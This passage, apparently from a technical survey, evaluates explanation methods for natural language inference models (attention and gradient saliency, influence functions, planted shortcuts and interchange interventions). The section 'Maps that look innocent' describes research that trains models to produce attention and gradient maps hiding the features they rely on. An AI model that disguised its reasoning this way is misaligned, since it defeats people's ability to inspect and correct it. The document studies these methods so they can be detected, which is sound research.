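The result also depends on how the agent receives the explanation. The figures in the table are for selected words marked with brackets. When Sun and colleagues listed the words after the sentences instead, the figure for single words fell from 8.3 points to 3.4, and phrase pairs were best in four of the six SNLI cases instead of five. Changing only the format affected the score more than the choice of method often did.

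An agent could also learn to read the label from the pattern of marks. If a method tended to mark verbs when the model predicted contradiction and nouns otherwise, the marks would reveal the prediction without explaining it. Jacovi and Goldberg raised this problem with their imagined system of random highlights. Attribution methods use the trained model to choose the words, so the choice can carry information about the prediction, although Sun and colleagues argue that input highlights add no information beyond the sentences.

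Their last measure was how concentrated an explanation is. They treated the scores as shares of a total and calculated the entropy, which is low when a few items have most of the score. For BERT on SNLI, gradient-based word pairs had an entropy of 2.30, equivalent to about ten pairs with equal scores, while word pairs from raw attention had an entropy of 1.43, equivalent to about four. For BART, attention had the higher entropy, at 2.53 compared with 2.13 for gradients. Entropy may indicate how easy a map is to take in, but it doesn't measure whether the map is correct.

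### Are the explanations useful to people?

Sun and colleagues rely on an agent because earlier work found that its scores correlate with human judgements of usefulness. There is much less evidence from people who use explanations of inference models. Neither the user sessions with NLIZE nor the readability ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected measured whether anyone understood the model better.

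Fact-checking is closely related to inference, and Sun's doctoral thesis includes a study in which people used evidence and written explanations to check a system's verdicts. They generally considered the evidence itself the most reliable source. For SNLI, the equivalent of the evidence is a one-sentence premise that takes seconds to read, so a heat map is unlikely to help anyone decide whether a label is right. It could still help a developer find out why the model chose a wrong label, but training an agent to copy labels does not measure that.

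### How much of this applies to attention saliency?

Sun and colleagues did not test attention saliency. The closest of their nine methods is the gradient-based scoring of word pairs, which also combines gradients with the attention between two words. On SNLI, its pairs matched the annotators' links better than random pairs did, by 12 points for BERT and 19 for BART, but slightly worse than pairs from raw attention. The gradient-based pairs helped the agent about half a point more than raw attention did when the agent received brackets, and at least a point less when it received a list.

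Adding gradients to attention therefore did not consistently improve agreement or simulatability, and the gradient-based pairs mostly did worse than chance on comprehensiveness. These pairs were plausible despite their poor comprehensiveness, which is a reason for caution about the garden maps, since they also look sensible.

The evidence is indirect, however, because the test replaces words, while attention saliency ranks alignments between words. Masking "playing" and "nap" removes everything the two words contribute to the label, but attention saliency isolates the effect of their alignment. Both words could matter a lot even if their alignment has little effect, or the reverse.

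The models also differ in that ESIM aligns the two sentences once, whereas BERT compares all the words with each other in each of its 12 layers. By the upper layers, the vector at "nap" contains information from the whole pair, so a high score for "playing" and "nap" may not reflect the relation between those two words. Attention saliency also uses a derivative at a single point instead of integrated gradients.

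The problem with matching phrases may also have lowered the scores of word pairs. Masking a premise word and its counterpart in the hypothesis can leave the hypothesis entailed, while masking random words is more likely to break a match. But the problem applies equally to word pairs from Shapley values and from attention, which had much better comprehensiveness, so it cannot explain why the gradient version did so badly.

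### Objections to deletion tests

The unnatural text that erasure can produce is a bigger problem when a test deletes most of a sentence. In *Pathologies of neural models make interpretations difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an SNLI hypothesis, as measured by the gradient, for as long as the predicted label stayed the same. Often only one or two words remained. The model was still confident in its label, but people could make no sense of what was left.

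Such a remnant would have excellent sufficiency. If the nap hypothesis shrank to "nap" and the model still predicted contradiction with a probability of 0.93, the sufficiency score would be only 0.02. The deletion test can't distinguish between two interpretations of this score. The model may behave erratically on fragments, in which case the score doesn't show how it handled the full sentence. Or the model may really have based its answer on "nap", because SNLI's crowdworkers often wrote contradictions about sleeping, in which case the remnant is a faithful explanation of a bad model.

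Sun describes one refinement of these tests that perturbs word vectors instead of deleting words, and another that rescales the scores to make them comparable between models. The mask token that Sun and colleagues used is also less disruptive than deletion for BERT, which learned from masked text before it was trained on SNLI. None of these changes fully removes the objection, since a premise with half its words masked is still unlike anything in the corpus.

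A separate objection is that the measures can contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, *infidelity*. Infidelity treats the attributions $\phi$ as a prediction of how the score will respond to a change $I$ in the input, and averages the squared error:

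$$
\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I - [\,s(x) - s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big]
$$

The proof is a small example, which can be read as a four-word input with a score of 20. Deleting the words one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give the words different attributions, and the deletion tests use each explanation's two highest-ranked words. Infidelity is averaged over the four single deletions.

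| Attributions for words 1 to 4 | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The explanation with perfect infidelity scores worst of the three on both other measures. Word 1 has by far the largest effect when deleted alone, but words 1 and 2 by themselves produce a score of only 1 out of 20.

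The disagreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency comes from interactions between words. If each word added a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others, deleting a set of words would lower the score by what they contributed, and keeping only that set would lower it by what the rest contributed. The two measures would always add up to the same total, so they could never rank two explanations in opposite orders. Such conflicts are likely in inference because it depends on interactions between the two sentences.

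The proof shows that the measures can conflict, but not how often. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues ranked types of phrase link by their effect on the models, comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagreed strongly in 4% of cases and moderately in 13%. Conflicts seem more common when different kinds of explanation are compared, since phrase pairs scored best on sufficiency in Sun and colleagues' comparison but never on comprehensiveness. Jiang and colleagues' test of ESIM's alignments and Serrano and Smith's test of attention weights also measure different things, since the first resembles sufficiency and the second is closer to comprehensiveness.

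Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness does not determine which comparison matters, so researchers have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is meant to show and what people will use it for. A derivative, for instance, is meant to predict the effect of a small change, so the matching test is infidelity under small changes to the alignment scores, which the signed derivative passes almost by definition. But Ghaeini and colleagues claimed that salient alignments contribute most to the decision. Testing this requires removing the alignments and measuring how far the class score falls, which is comprehensiveness applied to alignments instead of words.

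All these measures are substitutes for comparing an explanation with the correct one, which researchers normally do not know. In an experiment with language models in Sun's thesis, researchers knew the correct explanation because they controlled which passage of the input the answer came from. Explanations that scored well on faithfulness did not necessarily point to the right passage, and the widely used gradient-based methods were of little help in finding it.

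## Can these methods reveal a model that relies on shortcuts?

Researchers know the correct explanation when they know that a model relies on a *shortcut*, a pattern in the data that predicts the label without the reasoning the task is meant to require. For the imagined model that answers "contradiction" whenever sleep is mentioned, the only correct map marks "nap" and leaves the premise blank. Natural language inference suits this kind of test because its main datasets contain several well-documented shortcuts.

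### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI with a bidirectional LSTM. This classifier beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten inference datasets. The margin was widest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where crowdworkers had written each hypothesis to fit a label.

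The workers' habits explain much of this. They often contradicted a caption by writing "nobody" or "no", or by describing someone sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. They replaced "dog" with "animal" for entailment, and added a reason or purpose for neutral pairs. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that SNLI's instructions encouraged some of these habits, because the worked example used "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and a purpose clause for neutral.

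Of the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI, even the most common appears in only 3.2% of contradictions. A model that uses such words as clues must combine many of them, so a reader who looks for one giveaway word in a heat map may not find it.

Hypothesis length is another clue to the label, since about half of SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. In the neutral garden example, Ghaeini and colleagues attributed the label to the phrase "with her family". The phrase also lengthens the hypothesis from eight words to eleven, so a model that relied partly on length could predict neutral too. Replacing it with "while playing there", which is equally long but follows from the premise, would help to separate the two explanations.

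Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their classifier got right without the premise, and hard ones, which it got wrong. ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on these clues. ESIM can't rely on them alone, because a model that copied the classifier would score zero on the hard pairs. It probably uses both the clues and the premise, in proportions that vary from pair to pair, so a faithful explanation of single predictions would be valuable.

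*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers also do well without the premise when language models write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses worked much better on another's than on SNLI's human-written ones, which suggests that the language models' hypotheses share patterns that differ from those in human writing.

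*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a countermeasure that gives less weight in training to examples a hypothesis-only model can solve. Leaving out this step lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points, so ordinary test accuracy is a poor measure of whether it works. The paper predicts that the reweighted model will attend more to how the sentences relate. Comparing attributions before and after the reweighting could test this, provided the attributions are reliable.

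### Treating matching words as entailment

The second well-known shortcut is to predict entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models do this and built a test set called HANS. In all 30,000 of its pairs, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but only half the hypotheses follow. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

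McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. ESIM scored 77% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, it was right at least 98% of the time when the premise entailed the hypothesis, and 1% to 2% when it did not. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI and between 4% and 16% on the HANS pairs without entailment, where guessing would give 50%.

MultiNLI has few examples that would teach a model not to rely on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, and about half of those 261 have a negation in the premise, which is another easy clue. When they added examples like those in HANS to the training data, ESIM labelled all the misleading pairs correctly. The decomposable attention model, which has no access to word order, was still correct on only 26% of the pairs with rearranged words.

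These scores describe behaviour over thousands of artificial sentences and don't show how a model handled a particular pair. Ghaeini and colleagues' ESIM-50, trained on SNLI, correctly rejected the hypothesis that swaps the numbers of men with and without shirts, even though all its words occur in the premise.

### What the maps would look like

Suppose an ESIM has learned to predict contradiction from "nap" alone. Its attention map would probably still pair "kid" with "kid" and "playing" with "nap", because ESIM computes alignments from the encoded words whether or not later layers use them. A reader would see a comparison between the two sentences that doesn't affect the predicted label.

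Word saliency should do better. If the score doesn't depend on the premise, the derivative for every premise word is exactly zero, and a map covering both sentences on one scale would leave the premise blank. But saturation can also produce derivatives near zero, so a blank premise does not prove that the model ignored it. Agreement with human highlights would not reliably expose this shortcut either. For neutral pairs, e-SNLI highlights words only in the hypothesis, so a model that never uses the premise could match those highlights perfectly.

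For attention saliency, the result depends on how "nap" reaches the classifier. If the model uses only the word's own vector, changing an alignment has no effect, so every cell is zero. A plot that rescales each map separately could hide this.

The other route can produce a more misleading map. ESIM gives each premise word a summary of the hypothesis, and the later layers could detect "nap" in those summaries while ignoring the premise words. Say the score rises by 1 for each unit of attention on "nap" and doesn't respond to other words. The derivative in this direction is then $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the attention weight on "nap". If "playing" has a weight of 0.6 and "kid" a weight of 0.05, their saliencies are 0.24 and about 0.05. The map would highlight "playing" and "nap" as if the model had used the conflict between them, when it had only used the presence of "nap", which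 it detects most easily through the premise word that attends to it most. Ghaeini and colleagues' map for the nap hypothesis, with its strong cells between "is playing" and "taking a nap", is compatible with either explanation.

Reliance on word overlap is harder to see in any of these displays. In the doctor and actor example, an attention map would align each content word with the same word in the other sentence, just as it would if the hypothesis followed from the premise. The model makes its mistake because it fails to use the words "was" and "by" and the order of the nouns. Low saliency on "by" would be a hint, but function words often have low saliency anyway.

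### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, doubted that highlighting single words could explain inference at all, and compared it with a method that points to training examples instead. *Influence functions* come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. They estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more, without retraining the model. In the form Han and colleagues use, the influence of training example $i$ on a prediction is

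$$
I_i = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pred}} \cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_i
$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L_i$ is the gradient of the example's training loss with respect to the model's parameters, $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pred}}$ is the corresponding gradient for the label the model predicted, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means the model would be less confident without the example.

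The theory assumes a much simpler kind of model than BERT, so Han and colleagues first checked the estimates. They removed the most positively influential tenth of the 10,000 MultiNLI training pairs and retrained BERT. Its confidence in its original predictions fell by 11.6% on average, while removing a random tenth made almost no difference.

They then deleted single words from the test inputs, choosing those with the most positive, the most negative and the median score under gradient times input. The table gives the percentage of the most influential training examples that remained among the top 0.1% after the deletion.

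| Deleted word | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive saliency | 65.2 | 46.0 |
| Median saliency | 84.2 | 79.3 |
| Most negative saliency | 75.6 | 33.0 |

For sentiment, the list of influential training examples changed most when the word that most supported the prediction was deleted, as Han and colleagues expected, but for inference it changed most when the word that most opposed the prediction was deleted. In a second comparison, training examples that shared the most salient word were more influential than others for sentiment but not for inference. Han and colleagues conclude that saliency and influence agree on sentiment but can give very different explanations of inference.

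That conclusion is a little strong, because the disagreement doesn't establish which method was wrong. In both tasks the words with extreme scores mattered more than the word with the median score, so the size of the saliency was informative and only its sign was odd. The inference results also come from 30 HANS pairs, in which the premise contains every hypothesis word. Deleting almost any content word from the premise therefore breaks the overlap the model may be relying on.

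Influence functions gave better evidence of the overlap shortcut. For one passive sentence that BERT labelled correctly, the most influential training pairs were on unrelated topics, but the premise and hypothesis in each pair shared most of their words. Han and colleagues measured this tendency by fitting a curve to influence against overlap. It was about five times as strong for HANS pairs as for 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, and just as strong when BERT predicted non-entailment as when it predicted entailment. BERT therefore seems to have detected the overlap even when it did not follow the shortcut.

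They caution that a pattern among influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model exploited it. Someone also has to suspect the pattern before they can look for it. Each test input took about ten minutes of computation, even with a reduced training set.

*XplaiNLI* (Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2020) presents an interface that starts from suspected shortcuts. It labels a sentence pair with a natural-logic system, a fine-tuned BERT and a hybrid that chooses between them. The natural-logic explanations list the rules the system applied. For BERT, the interface instead checks the sentences for negation, word overlap, unusual length and telltale words, and displays any it finds. Users can add words to check for, such as "asleep". The display shows which shortcuts were available for a pair and whether they fit the predicted label, but it contains no evidence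 from inside BERT that the model used them.

### Planting a shortcut

When shortcuts occur naturally in the data, there is some doubt about what a model uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) removed most of this doubt by planting their own shortcuts. They inserted artificial tokens into copies of training texts and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, the order of two tokens determined it, and neither token was informative alone. The trained models scored almost 100% on new texts labelled the same way, while models trained without the planted data scored 50%, so the trained models must have relied on the planted tokens.

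Bastings and colleagues used several attribution methods to rank the words of each text, then measured what share of the planted tokens ranked at the top. The table shows some of their results for short film reviews.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Average of the gradient's entries | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
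| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The best method for BERT can be nearly useless for an LSTM, and vice versa. The norm of the gradient, or plain word saliency, found the planted tokens in BERT almost every time, but in the LSTM it found only about half of an ordered pair. Gradient times input worked well on the LSTM and poorly on BERT. Averaging the gradient's signed entries did badly on both, which is a reason to doubt the similar sums that Ghaeini and colleagues used in saliency training. Another group found planted tokens in BERT no more than 13% of the time, and Bastings and colleagues attribute this to the same averaging.

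The experiments covered sentiment and toxic comments, not natural language inference, and each result comes from a single training run. Of the planted shortcuts, the ordered pair is the closest to inference because it depends on a relation between two words. But even a perfect score would only mean that the method ranked both tokens highly, not that it revealed the relation between them.

The same design would make a good test of attention saliency. One could plant one token in the premise and another in the hypothesis, let the combination determine the label, and check whether the cell joining them is the darkest in the grid. Training a second ESIM with a planted token only in the hypothesis would show how often the grid displays a link that the model doesn't use.

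### Do the maps depend on what the model has learned?

A weaker requirement is that a map should change when the model loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The plain gradient maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly did. The guided backpropagation maps therefore could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

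Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave intermediate results. The signs of their values soon became unrelated to the original signs, but the outline of a bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the input image. A reader who saw only absolute values could have mistaken a random network's map for a real explanation.

This last result does not carry over directly to text. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on a BERT sentiment classifier, and randomising the weights made its integrated gradients dissimilar to the originals. They reason that embeddings lack the visible structure of an image, and that summing a word's scores over its embedding dimensions cancels what structure there is. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends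 on the task and the data. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed the test on purpose-built images with several objects.

Because of ESIM's architecture, randomising everything after the alignment stage would leave the attention map unchanged. Attention saliency would change, since its second factor comes from those later layers, but its first factor would still be the attention weight. Cells with almost no attention would therefore stay pale, and many of the dark cells could stay dark. The weight has the same role here as the input image in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Ghaeini and colleagues also use absolute values, which removes the sign, where the change in those tests was clearest. Comparing Ghaeini and colleagues' garden maps with maps from an ESIM randomised in this way would show how much of the pattern comes from attention alone.

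### Maps that look innocent

Models can be deliberately trained to produce misleading attention maps. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to put very little attention on words they needed, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. None of the tasks was natural language inference. One was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. Three people judged 66% of the predictions to be influenced by gender when shown ordinary attention maps, and none when shown the manipulated ones, although both models used gender.

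In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) combined a BERT model trained on SNLI with a second network that had large gradients but almost no effect on the output. The combined model made the same prediction as the original for 98% of pairs, but the first word of the premise had the highest gradient-based score in 98.3% of pairs, up from 0.6%. In a version that targeted function words, a function word ranked first in 79.2% of pairs, up from 5.1%.

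Integrated gradients barely changed: the first word ranked highest in 2.5% of pairs and function words in 3.9%. A function with small enough ripples can have steep slopes while its value stays almost level. A derivative at one point picks up the slope of a ripple, whereas integrated gradients add up slopes over a long path, where the ripples largely cancel. Attention saliency is a derivative at one point, so it should be vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation, though Wang and colleagues did not test it.

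These are worst cases. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for hiding the words it uses, so these cases don't measure how often such training produces misleading maps. They do show that a model can predict well without its attention or gradients revealing those words.

The attention result is more directly relevant to ordinary models because of how the manipulated ones worked. In one task, a manipulated LSTM still classified over 99% of texts correctly after Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the decisive words to zero, since the LSTM had already passed information about them to neighbouring words. ESIM also runs an LSTM before its attention step, so low attention to a word is weak evidence that ESIM ignores it, even if nobody has manipulated the model.

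Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. Changing the sentences is a simpler way to test for a specific suspected shortcut. If the premise becomes "A kid is asleep in the garden", the nap hypothesis follows from it, but a model that relies on "nap" alone will still predict contradiction.

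## How are transformers and large language models explained on this task?

ESIM computes one grid of alignment scores and runs two layers of LSTMs, so Ghaeini and colleagues could plot most of what interested them in a few figures. Transformers such as BERT have no LSTM gates to plot, and they have far more attention. BERT processes the premise and the hypothesis as one sequence, with a marker at the start and a separator after each sentence. Each layer contains several attention *heads*. A head turns the vector of every token $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and computes

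$$
a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\exp(q_i\cdot k_1/\sqrt d)+\dots+\exp(q_i\cdot k_n/\sqrt d)}, \qquad
\text{output}_i = a_{i1}v_1+\dots+a_{in}v_n
$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The weights work as they do in ESIM, except that they also connect words within the same sentence. Each layer adds the heads' outputs to the vectors that the tokens already have, and the classifier receives only the final vector at the opening marker. In ESIM, the vector for "nap" can reach the classifier without any attention. In BERT it has to travel through attention, but it can take any of the heads and pass through any other token on the way.

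The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If every word of the garden premise and the nap hypothesis is one token, the input has 19 tokens, and each of the 144 heads computes a grid of 361 attention weights. The total is 51,984 weights, compared with 63 alignment scores in ESIM. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) notes that a language model with 70 billion parameters has thousands of heads. Researchers therefore have to decide which of these values to show and how to combine them.

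### Integrating over attention weights

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, cite the 2018 case study and take the idea of differentiating through attention into BERT. For head $h$ in a layer with attention weights $A$, they compute

$$
\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha
$$

Here $F(\alpha A)$ is the model's output for a label when every weight in $A$ is scaled to a fraction $\alpha$ of its real value. The method is integrated gradients with zero attention as the baseline. In practice, averaging the derivative at 20 points approximates the integral and takes about a second for a 128-token input.

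Self-attention attribution corrects the saturation of attention saliency in two ways. First, it differentiates with respect to the weights after the softmax and multiplies by the weight. In the earlier example, when the weight of "playing" on "nap" rose to 0.98, attention saliency fell to about 0.03, whereas self-attention attribution would give that alignment 0.98. Second, it integrates the derivative. This makes no difference in that example, because the score is linear in the weights, but it matters when a later stage is flat. Suppose the score is twice the weight on "nap" until the score reaches 1, and then stops rising. At a weight of 0.7 the derivative is zero, and so is attention saliency, although the alignment has raised the score by 1. The integral recovers this full increase.

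The method also keeps the sign of each attribution, which attention saliency discards, but it needs a baseline that BERT never encounters. Shrinking the attention weights makes them sum to less than 1, whereas softmax always makes them sum to 1. Part of each attribution therefore depends on how BERT behaves with weights it could not normally produce.

Hao and colleagues illustrate the method with one head and a MultiNLI pair that BERT labels as a contradiction. The attention map is dense, with large weights on the separators. The attribution map is sparse, with low scores for the separators and most of the attribution on the connections between "don't" in the premise and "I know" in the hypothesis. As with the garden maps, a person would choose the same words, but the example alone can't show that BERT's prediction depended on them.

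Their tests on whole heads are more informative. They scored each head by its largest attribution, averaged over 200 held-out examples, and removed the lowest-scoring heads first. With only 10% of the heads left (about 14 of 144), BERT still labelled roughly 60% of MultiNLI pairs correctly. An alternative ranking, which multiplies each weight by its derivative at a single point and drops the sign, left accuracy at about 40%, not far above the third expected from guessing. This alternative is closely related to attention saliency. On the other datasets the two rankings were about equally good, so the advantage of integrating appeared mainly under heavy pruning.

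In another test, keeping only the two highest-scoring heads in each layer reportedly preserved nearly 97% accuracy. The unpruned model stays below 97% on every class in all four datasets, so this figure probably comes from selected examples.

To show how information moves between layers, Hao and colleagues add up the attributions of all heads in a layer, keep the connections that exceed 40% of the layer's maximum, and join them into a tree that ends at the opening marker. In the tree for one entailed MultiNLI pair, the words of one sentence join at "supplement" and those of the other at "add something extra", and then the two branches connect. Across MultiNLI, connections were mostly between nearby words in the first two layers and spanned longer distances in the top three. Hao and colleagues infer that BERT encodes each sentence first and matches them later, which is the order ESIM's designers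 built in by hand.

Hao and colleagues also used the highest-scoring connections to attack the model. Inserting "with" and "math" into the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailed pairs from 82.9% to 0.8%. They attribute the drop to an over-reliance on matching words. But a hypothesis with extra content often no longer follows from the premise. If "A kid is having fun in the garden" gains the words "with math", neutral is arguably the correct label. Similarly, inserting "sometimes" disrupted contradictions, but a kid who is playing now may well nap sometimes, so the pair may no longer be a contradiction. Hao and colleagues don't compare these insertions with random words, so the attack is weak evidence that attribution found patterns the model had overlearned.

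### One layer at a time, and relevance instead of gradients

The attention weights of upper layers depend on what lower layers compute. If a method shrinks the weights in all layers together, it overrides that dependence and can distort the gradients for lower layers. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, therefore shrink the weights of one layer $i$ at a time and let the model compute the others as usual:

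$$
\text{Attr}(A_i) = A_i \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/i}(\alpha A_i)}{\partial A_i}\,d\alpha
$$

Summing the results over heads and layers gives one score per pair of tokens, which restores a single grid like the one for ESIM, but it also lets positive and negative scores from different layers cancel. Hao and colleagues had written their own formula for a single layer, so it is not entirely clear how much this *layer-wise attention attribution* differs from it.

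Ye and colleagues tested the method on question answering, where a model also compares two texts. One question asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients on single words highlighted "documentary" in both descriptions, which suggests that the model compared them. But when either or both were replaced with "romance", the model still answered yes. The pairwise map gave low scores to the connections involving "documentary", so it predicted the model's behaviour better than the word map, though it looked less sensible. Across their datasets, pairwise scores predicted behaviour more reliably than single-word scores.

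The same method did poorly on SNLI. When Sun and colleagues masked the gradient-based word pairs it produced, those pairs mostly did worse than random ones. However, the tests differed as well as the tasks, because Ye and colleagues changed words to produce realistic new inputs, while masking leaves gaps. Replacing "nap" with "walk", or "playing" with "sleeping", would apply Ye and colleagues' kind of test to inference.

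Relevance propagation is an alternative to gradients in transformers too. An attention weight multiplies a word's value vector much as an LSTM gate multiplies its input, so under Arras and colleagues' rule for gates, the vector would receive all the relevance and the weight none. This would produce scores for words or parts of the model, but no map of alignments.

Current work uses relevance mostly to rank parts of a model. The standard way to measure the importance of a head is *activation patching*: run the model on two inputs that differ in the relevant respect, copy the head's output from one run into the other, and record the change in the answer. This takes a separate run for each head. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare two quick approximations. The first multiplies the difference between the two outputs by a gradient averaged along the path between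 them:

$$
\text{score}(c) \approx (a'_c - a_c)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{k/m}
$$

where $a_c$ and $a'_c$ are the outputs of component $c$ in the two runs and $M$ measures the answer. The second, *relevance patching*, replaces the averaged gradient with a relevance signal that keeps the total credit constant from layer to layer and needs only one backward pass.

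The two approximations often disagree. Over six tasks and several language models, their scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The sets of heads and feedforward blocks they selected for the same task overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. The gradient method's sets for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. None of the six tasks was natural language inference, but explanations of inference models will probably depend at least as much on the method as on the sentences.

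### Swapping states between sentence pairs

All these scores measure how much a part of the model matters, but not what information it carries. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested for that information directly in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They built MoNLI, a set of 2,678 pairs in which the hypothesis replaces one word of the premise with a more general or more specific one. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but "not" reverses the direction, so "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers". About 45% of the pairs contain "not". The label is always entailment or neutral, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

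| Model trained on SNLI | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | With "not", after extra training | SNLI, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 96.2 | 56.9 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.0 | 90.5 |

BERT's 2.2% accuracy means it treated negated pairs almost exactly like the others, because only 38 examples in its SNLI training data have a negation in both sentences. These errors would be a useful test of heat maps, since a faithful heat map should show that "not" hardly affected the label. After extra training on negated pairs, BERT and ESIM both handled negation with words they had not been trained to negate, though ESIM lost much of its accuracy on SNLI.

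A model can solve MoNLI by finding out which of the two words is more general, then reversing the answer if the sentences contain "not". Geiger and colleagues used an *interchange intervention* to test whether the retrained BERT worked this way.

1. Run BERT on a negated pair with "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis. The correct label is entailment.
2. Run it on a second pair, with "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis, and save the vector at "dogs" after the third layer.
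3. Run the first pair again, but put the saved vector in place of the one at "elms" after the third layer, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Compare the label with the procedure's prediction. The word relation now runs from specific to general and the sentence still contains "not", so the label should change to neutral.

If the second pair contains no negation, its label is entailment. Swapping in a vector that carried only the answer would then leave the label unchanged, so the swap can test whether the vector carries the word relation or only the answer.

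Geiger and colleagues made this swap for every ordered pair of MoNLI examples, about seven million pairs. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap gave the predicted label. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be below one hundred-millionth. BERT therefore stores the word relation at this point for some examples and uses it later.

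The largest group makes up less than 4% of MoNLI and involves only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words. But the criterion is strict, since a group of 98 examples requires more than 9,000 successful swaps, and the researchers searched only one of 36 candidate locations exhaustively. The results therefore set a lower limit on how much of MoNLI BERT solves in this way, and it may solve other examples the same way.

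In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on a harder artificial dataset with quantifiers, adjectives, adverbs and negation. A natural-logic procedure assigns the labels by working out the relations between matching phrases and combining them step by step. BERT scored 88.5% on this dataset and a bidirectional LSTM scored 46.3%. With a million swaps per location, BERT matched the procedure on sizeable groups of examples for almost every kind of phrase, while the groups for the LSTM were much smaller. The best match in BERT for the relation between the two object phrases, for instance, was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the premise.

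They also compared the swaps with two older techniques. *Probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from internal vectors, detected the phrase relation at almost every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few of them. Much of the information that a probe can find therefore has no role in the answer. Integrated gradients matched the swap results better, giving high scores to the locations where swaps succeeded and low scores to those where they failed. This is some of the best evidence that a gradient-based method can find the right locations in an inference model, although the scores do not show that those locations hold a relation between phrases.

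*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns the test into a training method, much as saliency learning did with derivatives. It trains BERT so that swaps have the right effect, on the hypothesis that a model that fully represented the phrase relations would solve the task perfectly.

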